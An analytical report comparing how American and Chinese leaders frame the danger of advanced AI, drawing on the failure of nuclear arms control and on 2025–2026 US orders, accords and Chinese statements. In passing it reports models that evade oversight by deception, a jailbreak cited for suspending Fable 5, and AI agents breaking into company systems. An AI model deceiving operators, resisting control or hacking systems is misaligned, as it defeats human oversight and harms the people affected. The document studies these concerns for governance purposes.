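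The Soviet position shifted once in the six months after Baruch's speech, although Atomic Archive says that neither side moved at all. On 9 November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. If inspection had been the real obstacle, this should have brought the sides closer. Holloway warns against reading much into the proposal. A scientific adviser had complained in October that the Soviet delegation looked as if it opposed verification altogether, so the new wording repaired a weak public position. Work on the Soviet bomb continued.

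Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The second half allows a more hopeful reading, in which Stalin refused only because he expected Truman to refuse. The two leaders would then have been racing because neither trusted the other, as in the numerical example. But a memory that old is weak evidence for this reading, and historians generally think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control.

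The better explanation for Stalin's position is that he did not share the sense of threat. Truman's case is more mixed, because he had some interest in international control before distrust took over. The disputes over inspection and the order of steps were serious in themselves, and they were harder to settle because each leader feared the other's advantage at least as much as the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than were needed to produce it, so we can't conclude from this case that a shared fear would have led to a treaty. Wu also doubts that foreseeing the arms race more clearly would have prevented it.

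One reason the fear was not shared may be that only one country had the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of the weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would look like. The treaty is weak evidence that leaders ranked the danger above advantage, though, because it let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons while other states were to forgo them. By then both superpowers had also built the bomb into their defence plans, a process of technological lock-in that *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines.

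### What the Bletchley Declaration proves

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued a joint declaration on AI at Bletchley Park in England. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. The declaration is good evidence that the US and Chinese governments were willing to say a danger exists.

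The declaration is weaker evidence that the governments that signed it had the same danger in mind. It mentions deliberate misuse, problems of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation, among other things, and a government could sign while worrying about only one of them. It also calls many of the risks international, which comes close to saying that they threaten everyone, but a risk can cross borders without endangering humanity.

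The declaration settles nothing about relative advantage. It set no limits on AI systems and gave inspectors no access to laboratories, so neither government had to give anything up to sign. Two weeks earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and the declaration did not require it to reconsider them. Neither Joe Biden nor Xi Jinping attended, so the signatures are little evidence of either leader's personal commitment.

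The signatures could not reassure either side much. Suppose every government that takes the danger seriously would sign such a text, and so would nine in ten of those that don't. A leader who was 70 percent sure that her rival was serious should be about 72 percent sure after he signs. That is still below the 80 percent she needed in the earlier example before it made sense to hold back.

On 14 December 1946, a committee of the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a similar text, a resolution on arms reduction that kept most of the wording the Soviet foreign minister had proposed. It urged faster work on keeping atomic weapons out of national arsenals, but the United States and the Soviet Union both continued their bomb programmes.

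### Evidence from speeches to sacrifice

A step is more informative if an unconvinced government would be unlikely to take it. Suppose only one in ten unconvinced governments would accept a burdensome measure, while every convinced one would. The leader who began at 70 percent would then be about 96 percent sure that her rival was convinced. For Washington and Beijing, the rough order of evidence, from weakest to strongest, is as follows.

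1. Speeches and joint declarations. A government that only wants to look responsible will produce these too.
2. Papers that each government writes for its own officials. If both describe the same danger, such as loss of control, and treat it as a threat whichever country builds the system, the leaders may agree on more than words.
3. Budgets and negotiating instructions. Money for emergency planning, or authority for negotiators to offer something of value, suggests that a leader takes the danger seriously. Stalin's approval of inspection wording is a warning that some instructions are tactical.
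4. Openness that carries a risk. A government might report its own AI accidents to the rival or let foreign inspectors into its data centres, although either could reveal a weakness.
5. Binding limits on a country's own AI developers that stay in force when the rival has not matched them. Domestic politics can also produce such limits, so the reasons that leaders gave at the time matter.
6. Advantage given up. The strongest evidence would be a leader halting a system that would have put the country ahead, in a way that the other side can check.

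Leaders may be concerned about advanced AI even when there is no strong evidence that they are. Two leaders who fear the technology but distrust each other will also race, and their public conduct may look the same as that of leaders who want to win.

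## How United States leaders have framed AI danger since 2023

Judged by the measures they adopted, Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both treated advanced AI mainly as a matter of national security, although they disagreed sharply about how closely to watch American developers. Official American texts about AI danger also describe what is under threat and from whom or what, but the measures are usually the best guide to which danger officials are acting on. An official who says that AI could harm everyone but restricts only foreigners is acting on a foreign danger.

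### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

| Text | Under threat | From what | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | American security, economy and public health | Weapons design, cyberattacks, models that evade human control | Developers report training and safety tests to the government |
| Biden's national security memorandum, October 2024 | American security and technical lead | Rivals who steal or overtake American AI; unsafe systems | Faster military use, voluntary testing, limits on some uses |
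| Congressional commission's report, November 2024 | American lead | China reaching human-level AI first | A programme like the Manhattan Project |
| Trump's executive order, January 2025 | American dominance | Biden's rules | Agencies remove barriers to AI development |
| Vice President JD Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | American industry and workers | Heavy regulation, authoritarian governments | Build, and regulate lightly |
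| Trump's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | American dominance | China, red tape | More data centres, exports to allies, security tests of models |

American policy already covered loss of control over AI in 2023. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry, to make developers of the largest models report to the government. His definition of a dangerous model included one that could escape human oversight by deception. But he described the harm as a threat to the United States, although it might reach every country.

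The memorandum a year later put leadership first among its aims. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, still defends that reasoning. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. The argument has some merit, because a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on testing and still be ahead, which a country level with its rival cannot do. But it works only if a president is willing to give up some of the lead for safety once he has it, and in the meantime China sees only the lead, not the plan to use it for safety.

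The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, went much further in its November 2024 report. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. The commissioners asked for long contracts and top priority for supplies, but included no plan for controlling the resulting AI. The omission is odd because the first Manhattan Project produced the weapon that Truman and Stalin then failed to bring under control. Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Energy Department's Genesis Mission in November 2025, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research.

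Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office. Three days later he told agencies to remove obstacles to American leadership, and his Action Plan that July promised to cut "red tape and onerous regulation", as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) recounts. In Paris, Vance told an international summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the United States declined to sign the closing statement. The Action Plan did acknowledge that nobody understands well how the most advanced models work internally, but it treated this as a problem mainly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence.

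Vance sounded less certain three months after Paris. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, asked him whether the United States could pause if AI began to slip out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. Inspectors could in principle reduce his doubt about whether China would.

### The June order and the suspension of Fable and Mythos

In May 2026 the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on testing advanced models, then called off the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that he would do nothing to hinder the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order.

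Under the order, developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before others get it. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of their ability in cyberattack and defence. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse that finds and repairs software flaws. Trump ruled out any compulsory licence. The order, reprinted in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), cites both "new national security considerations" and the goal of "global AI dominance". It addresses the danger that somebody will use AI to break into American computers. A model that deceived its operators but was not especially good at hacking would apparently fall outside the scheme.

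Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. To comply, the company shut both models down for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

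Most public information about the reason for the directive comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic was not a neutral source. It said the letter gave no details. It believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic replied that rival models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

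This was an extraordinary measure in the full sense. With one letter and no hearing, officials took a product off the market for 18 days that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people used. But they based the restriction on nationality, which makes more sense if they feared that foreigners would get a hacking tool than if they feared that the model itself might escape control. In the second case, American users would have worried them as much as foreign ones.

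Two things weaken that inference. Export-control law may have been the quickest legal power available, so officials with a broader worry might still have used it. The administration was also in a long dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had labelled the company a security risk and barred it from government work, a ban that a federal judge later found illegal, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. In the Fox News interview behind that report, Trump described punishing the company, saying that it had done something "very bad" and that "we shut them down fast". The newspaper took him to mean the ban on government work, but he dated the episode to three months earlier, which fits the June suspension better.

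### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

By September AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and several chief executives were asking for slower development and stronger oversight. Trump rejected both the warnings and the proposals. In a call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a Los Angeles conference, he said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). On this view, the warnings themselves threaten the country, because Americans might slow down in response.

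Two weeks later he put his name to a text that took some of those warnings seriously. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists what the companies promised:

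- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The companies also agreed to prevent their systems from hacking other systems in unintended ways. The danger here includes what a model might do without a spy or criminal directing it. This concern was new for Trump, though Biden's officials had included much the same concern in the 2023 order and had made reporting compulsory. No court can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that its measures might one day become law, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of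 accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. On the day of the signing, Trump also said that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do. Trump tasked it with making sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton's reason for this priority, quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), was that coming second would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and coming first would make it easier to deal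 with them.

Clayton, Trump's intelligence chief, largely agrees with Buchanan, who advised Biden. Buchanan says what the United States should use its lead for, but Clayton has not said what he would give up for safety once the country was safely ahead. He told CNBC that AI is a national security matter and that no American should think halting development is a good strategy, according to Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*.

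His group's charter does allow a broader view, since it requires him to review how agencies learn of "system failures" as well as hacks and jailbreaks. But his formal duties include plans for "SI-enabled threats" to America, a phrase quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, and "enabled" suggests a human enemy with a new tool. The Justice Department was more explicit, naming only people and organisations as threats when it set up its own task force under a memorandum of 13 October. The task force's purpose, quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), is to protect American leadership from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud and other unlawful conduct.

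Trump's first interview after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November was with Douthat, for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, and aired on 8 November. Asked about working with Democrats on AI safety, he agreed at once and said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* interpreted this as some openness to safeguards, and it was milder than "hoax".

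In the same exchange, Douthat reminded Trump that people in the industry speak of a 10 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was less real than people claim, according to Lautier in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. He said the Justice Department could manage the risk. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) quotes him as claiming that officials had telephoned the head of a big AI company who was "doing something bad with AI" and told him to get ready for jail. Such a threat may well frighten a chief executive, but it would have no effect on a system that its makers could not stop.

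By early December, Trump's position had changed little. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies had met officials and agreed to appoint internal teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The same outlet reported that Trump did not share the fear of AI escaping control and opposed slowing development. It also ran a headline that he and Xi had agreed on the need for safety measures, but without details this is weak evidence.

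### Disagreement within the American elite

The split inside the administration is over how much to supervise American companies. Before the May draft, some officials publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. Those officials lost, because both versions of the order forbade anything of the kind. The security agencies and the Treasury gained influence. Mondaq's *Executive Order On Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026) describes the order as giving the NSA and the Treasury central roles in an administration that had previously taken a hands-off approach. Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also sit on the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

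These appointments are better evidence of officials' duties than of their beliefs. Still, the choice of agencies probably affects how the government frames AI danger. The NSA and the intelligence director focus on foreign adversaries, the Treasury's clearinghouse deals with software flaws, and the Justice Department prosecutes crimes. None of them deals mainly with systems that misbehave without an enemy or a crime. Guo and Zhang's argument that each country's institutions make AI into their own kind of problem seems to apply within Washington too.

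Views on AI in Congress do not divide neatly by party. According to *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026), many Republicans share Trump's view that the United States must own AI before China does. Yet in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court instead. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models to government testing before release. The tests would cover dangers including loss of control, which makes the bill one of the clearer signs in Congress of concern about the systems themselves.

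Among Democrats, the former White House chief of staff Rahm Emanuel compared the current approach to driving on a wet road at night without headlights, and accused Trump of having nodded off. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) points out that his party's new majorities bring control of budgets, hearings and subpoenas. But a treaty would need 67 Senate votes, including those of many Republicans. An American president who wanted joint restraint with China would probably find some support in both parties, but there is no sign yet that it would come close to two-thirds of the Senate.

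The chief executives cannot commit the country, but they can influence the president. Musk helped to defeat the May draft and by September was calling for more oversight. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases, and his company's objection in June was to the lack of a fair process. He also believes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction here and questions why anyone would assume that the United States will still control an AI powerful enough to settle every contest between states. A person can consistently fear both a Chinese lead and the loss of control over AI, but the two fears conflict whenever caution causes delay, and Amodei's position leaves open which should then take priority.

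### A real shift, or new words for the same contest?

Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw the June order as a major change, and there is a fair case for that view. In 2025 the administration mainly complained that AI had too many rules. By the end of September 2026, it had set up classified testing, taken two leading models offline and persuaded six companies to accept outside auditors. The accord mentions systems that act in unintended ways. Outside government, fear of uncontrollable AI has also spread to foreign-policy journals, whose contributors now propose that the United States and China manage AI together, according to *The Jensen Huang Panic* in the Hindustan Times.

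On the other reading, only the vocabulary is new. This is literally true of a September order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Air Force command responsible for equipment soon had a "Data and Super Intelligence Strategy". ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* summarises the strategy, which deals with data labelling, software tools and staff training. Using the new term evidently does not mean that officials have AI escaping human control in mind.

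The administration has come to see AI as a security problem, and its willingness to switch off a commercial product in an afternoon suggests that it takes the problem seriously. But it wants to protect the United States, and it nearly always describes the source of danger as a foreign state, a criminal or a disloyal company. Washington has therefore securitized AI (treated it as a threat to the nation) without macrosecuritizing it (treating it as a threat to humanity). If Sears was right that national-security framings crowd out shared restraint, this approach may make agreement with China less likely, even though it produces more testing and caution at home.

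The accord is the main exception, and it is too weak to carry much. An administration that privately feared loss of control might have begun with exactly such a text, but so might one that only wanted to calm voters five weeks before an election. Some decisions due in 2027, or at least possible then, would separate the two readings better:

1. **The Force's report.** Clayton could treat a model that resists its operators as a threat in its own right, or he could list only what adversaries might do with it.
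2. **The accord in law.** Trump could sign a bill from the new Congress that lets officials block a release because of how the model behaves. Reporting rules alone would say much less.
3. **The next suspension.** Officials could halt an American system for every user, including the company's own engineers and the Pentagon, because its makers cannot control it. Another halt based on nationality, or one that spared military use, would point to the contest with China.
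4. **A narrowing lead.** Trump puts China one year behind. If the gap shrank to a few months and the safeguards stayed, that would be strong evidence that fear of AI was supporting them. If officials quietly dropped them, the safeguards were a luxury of being ahead.

The fourth would be the most convincing, and it is also the one that nobody can arrange in advance.

### Scoring the American side

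The condition on leaders requires Trump to make a sacrifice because AI endangers everyone, and he has not done so. The June suspension was a sacrifice, but as far as outsiders can tell, it was meant to keep American technology from foreigners. The accord required no sacrifice from him and left the companies free to develop whatever they liked.

Trump only partly reaches the first of the four levels of agreement set out earlier. He acknowledges a risk when he says that it can be managed, but he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax in September and played down the risk again in November. Nothing he has said or done shows that he believes an American system could threaten Americans as gravely as a Chinese one. The evidence suggests that he does not reach the third level, since he has made every safeguard he has discussed conditional on staying ahead of China. He also says that China has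 no guardrails, so even a president who ranked the danger first would expect no matching restraint from China if he shared Trump's view of Xi.

The American half of the condition is therefore not met (medium confidence). The public record is consistent, but most of it reports the same few speeches and documents, and the internal deliberations that might reveal a different view are not public. Trump also changes his position quickly. In June he signed what he had refused in May, and he went from rejecting guardrails to signing an accord in about two weeks.

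The reasons for the grade differ by official, and so would the remedy. In 2025, Vance doubted whether China would stop too, and a way to check Chinese compliance would directly address that doubt. Clayton thinks being first is the safest course, so he would need evidence that a lead does not bring control. Trump mostly does not believe in the danger, so verification would offer him little.

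## How Chinese leaders frame AI danger and whether Washington shares their view

In July 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that governments must "forestall loss of control" over AI. Two months later, Donald Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. But Xi also used his speech to complain about governments that stretch national security too far, and there is no public sign that he has given up anything of value because of the danger. China's conduct over two earlier dangers, nuclear war and climate change, gives some idea of how seriously to take his warning.

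### What Beijing did about nuclear weapons and the climate

Vuori searched some seventy years of Chinese official statements, arms-control policy and even protest movements for the argument that nuclear weapons threaten humanity. He found no instance of it, which he calls a "null result". China might seem the most likely nuclear power to make this argument, since it opposed nuclear weapons before it had any, called for their elimination when it tested its first in 1964, and has promised never to use them first.

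Mao Zedong attacked the atomic bomb as a tool of imperialism and called it a "paper tiger". In Moscow in 1957, he said that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would still be there. Nikita Khrushchev thought this naive and dangerous, and in 1959 broke a secret agreement to supply China with a bomb. In 1960s China, people who warned that nuclear war would destroy the world risked being called reactionary.

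Mao had a practical reason for this line. China could not reliably strike back after a nuclear attack until about 1980, and its strategy depended on the morale of a very large population. Telling people that the weapon could end civilisation would have helped whoever was threatening them with it. As early as 1945 Mao had reprimanded a party newspaper for playing up the bomb's destructive power.

Beijing also disliked the proposed remedies. In 1966 the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, described the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty as part of an "anti-China conspiracy" by the superpowers. China proposed that the superpowers disarm first, which allowed it to call for abolition, keep its weapons and stay on good terms with countries that had none. When the UN General Assembly voted on opening talks about a nuclear ban, China abstained, while the other recognised nuclear powers were opposed.

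Chinese leaders accepted more on climate change, though they seldom described it as a security issue. At a UN conference in 1972, China's delegate blamed pollution mainly on imperialist plunder. Since then, China has held that rich countries should carry more of the burden and that no agreement may limit its sovereignty or growth. In 2007 it told the UN Security Council that climate change was outside the Council's competence. But in 2014 it joined the United States in calling climate change one of the greatest threats facing humanity, and the next year it accepted emission commitments in Paris. China's representative told the Council in 2019 that climate change was undermining peace and stability, but in 2020 called it "a development issue rather than a security issue".

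Vuori calls this politicisation. Leaders treat the danger as a serious matter for policy and bargaining, but they do not claim that survival is at stake and that normal rules must be set aside. The approach served China well. The Kyoto Protocol required cuts only from developed states, and China gained from emissions trading and technology transfers. Its companies came to dominate the market for solar panels and wind turbines. When Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris Agreement, Xi could present China as a "torchbearer".

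In Vuori's comparison, Beijing took up global security causes that a superpower was promoting, such as the war on terror, and passed over those that came from campaigners and scientists. He has only four cases, so this is a tendency at most. If it holds for AI, a change of view in Washington would influence Beijing more than warnings from researchers would. The nuclear case also suggests that Beijing might see a proposal to halt AI development now as a trap. A halt would leave the United States ahead, and China's leaders saw a similar arrangement that way in the nuclear case.

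### Four worries behind one word

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials who say AI must be *anquan* and "controllable" may have any of four worries. An AI system might act against its operators. It might disturb social order, for instance by spreading rumours or destroying jobs. It might weaken the party's hold on power. Or other countries might use safety as a reason to keep the technology from China.

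Chinese diplomats have spoken about the danger of losing control of AI since at least 2023. That July, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, warned the Security Council against letting AI become a "runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to press a stop button. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. In October 2023 the Foreign Ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to always remain under human control and supported an international institution for AI within the UN. Technical officials have gone into more detail than diplomats. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 2025 includes loss of control among the dangers and, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, sets a separate tier for the most advanced systems.

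The party's language on AI in 2024 was probably about social stability. In the reform programme its Central Committee adopted that July, the party promised a system for overseeing AI safety and listed it among measures on public safety and emergencies. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI needed early warning and emergency response. Such a system could be useful against a runaway model, but governments also build similar systems for floods and epidemics, and Xi's wording doesn't show which use he had in mind.

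Chinese leaders' concern for regime security is clearest in binding rules. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to respect "core socialist values" and block output that incites people to overturn the state. The same concern probably explains why China talks about non-interference abroad. In July 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, issued an initiative on AI agents with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Johanna Costigan sees such phrases as an appeal to developing countries. Non-interference would also protect China's own political system from foreign rules about what AI may say.

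Equal access is the most constant theme. In its 2023 initiative, Beijing claimed that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its social system. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He named a shortage of AI chips among the obstacles, according to News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*. At the conference, the government also released its Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai (Geopolitechs, 2025). The plan called for a widely recognised framework for safety governance, so Beijing was promoting safety and access together.

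The Chinese state enforces rules on some of these concerns much more strictly than on others. A company can be punished for a chatbot that insults the party. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also in DigiChina's collection, says China imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general systems on which other products run. The 2025 framework is guidance, and the accompanying commitments by 17 Chinese AI companies are voluntary, according to China Daily. Judged by its measures, as Washington was, Beijing acts mainly to protect public order and party rule from possible harm by AI.

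### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi stated his position most fully in his keynote at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, quotes the first sentence as a promising signal but omits the second. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, an Associated Press report (Ng and Chan, 2026), emphasised the complaint about American curbs. A reader of either account alone would misjudge the speech, because Xi made the two demands together.

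He never said that AI could threaten human survival. He mentioned humanity many times, but nearly always as benefiting from AI. His concrete promises were 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with regional organisations such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. All concern access, and none would make an advanced model easier to control. In Vuori's terms, this is politicisation again, and it resembles what China said about the climate in the years before the Paris Agreement.

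Even so, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina, knows of no earlier occasion on which Xi spoke of losing control of AI in particular. He had raised the danger in January, but about future technologies in general. Arcesati is unsure what he meant. Chinese officials have used "controllable" to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's leading theory journal described human control broadly, including the preservation of people's judgment and power in an age of AI. That is quite different from the fear that a system will deceive its makers and resist being switched off. However, Xi may have been referring to flaws in the models themselves when he spoke of "inherent" risks.

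China's policy on open models is a rough test of whether its leaders expect to lose control of AI soon. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall them. A government that expected to lose control soon would probably hesitate to allow this. Yet Xi encouraged open source in the same speech, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its powerful open model Kimi K3 as the conference began. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says the government supports open models because they could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

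The test is not decisive, because Xi could believe that today's models are safe to publish and that later ones will not be. Media reports in the summer suggested that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models. Arcesati could not tell whether the motive was fear of badly behaved systems or of know-how leaking abroad. The details of any restrictions would help show which. A rule that keeps models from foreigners but lets Chinese firms use them freely would closely resemble Washington's suspension of Fable and Mythos.

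### The range of expert opinion in China

Some Chinese scientists are as worried about AI as anyone in the West. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He argued for caution again in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, published in English as *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (Zeng, 2026). Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

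Both men help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the government presents as its counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the association's creation a victory for a group that had long warned of catastrophe. But Carnegie thinks the government backed it mainly to have a place in international discussions, and that the immediate priority of China's leaders was growth through innovation.

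A second group studies international relations and wants practical cooperation. Xiao Qian (2026) argues in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, first written for *Foreign Policy*, that the two countries have begun to agree at least on the importance of AI safety. Her evidence is that the heads of leading laboratories, including DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, now speak openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence, but these executives do not make Chinese policy. Her colleague at Tsinghua University, Sun Chenghao, proposes a broader and less alarming agenda. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, he suggested that the governments exchange information on youth employment, among other things.

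Other scholars see the United States as the source of the danger. Ding and Jiang (2025) argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* that Washington is letting AI spread from conventional weapons into nuclear ones to keep its military superiority, and that this raises the risk of a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They want global rules for military AI, but they also want China to build up its own AI-enabled forces. American officials such as Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, also combine a national-security framing with support for cooperation.

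Qi Haotian of Peking University offers a reason why such different views make agreement hard. In *超越二元论* (Qi, 2025), he sorts AI relations between countries by how serious a risk is and how easily people can identify it. He argues that governments that perceive different levels of risk will differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the precautions they take. On this view, two governments could both want safety and still quarrel, because the one that sees less risk will regard the other's precautions as a pretext.

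In September 2026, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, made a proposal to address part of this problem. He suggested that China and the United States adopt a shared vocabulary for AI risks and graded responses to them. Under such a scheme, a minor malfunction might require only a notice to the other side, while an agent spreading through foreign networks might require an immediate joint effort to stop it. The proposal is more interesting than another university paper because CICIR is closer to the security services, but that affiliation does not make it government policy.

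Scholars in both countries have already done some of the work of defining AI terms. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI since October 2019, and each side has published three studies of AI terms, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). A separate suggestion on CISS's website is to borrow the three categories of the International AI Safety Report: misuse by people outside government, malfunction of advanced systems, and systemic risks. The two governments therefore have definitions to choose from but have not jointly adopted any.

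The Foreign Ministry, by contrast, criticised fearmongering that same September. This need not contradict Liu, because a ministry may object to alarm that casts China as the danger and still want a procedure for accidents. But the criticism does show that officials in Beijing dislike some kinds of warning, and terms for grading dangers have limited use if officials hesitate to call any danger grave. Still, the party tolerates far more alarm than it did in the 1960s, and its newspaper now interviews scientists about the dangers of superintelligence.

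### How far published texts reveal what leaders believe

Chinese official language is a fairly good guide to what officials are allowed to say and expected to work on. Phrases that top leaders adopt spread down through the system, so it matters that Xi gave safety more space in his July speech than Chinese leaders usually had. Lu recalls that leaders used to mention safety last, if at all. Schaefer expects the speech to lead to more testing of models before release.

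The same texts are a poor guide to what leaders believe. Mao, for example, belittled the bomb in public but worked hard to get one, and remarked that without "such a big thing" other countries would say that China did not count. Anyone who relied on his speeches would have concluded that he thought nuclear weapons unimportant. Xi could be doing the reverse and sounding more worried about AI than he is. According to Lu, Beijing needs foreign customers and governments to trust Chinese models as they approach the frontier, so it gains from sounding responsible whether or not its leaders are afraid.

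Outsiders have little access to Xi's more candid remarks on AI. Arcesati says that before the Shanghai speech, Xi made his most substantive statements on the subject in Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. The institutions under him may not share one settled view either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the internet regulator, the planning commission, the foreign and state-security ministries and the army among the bodies involved in AI.

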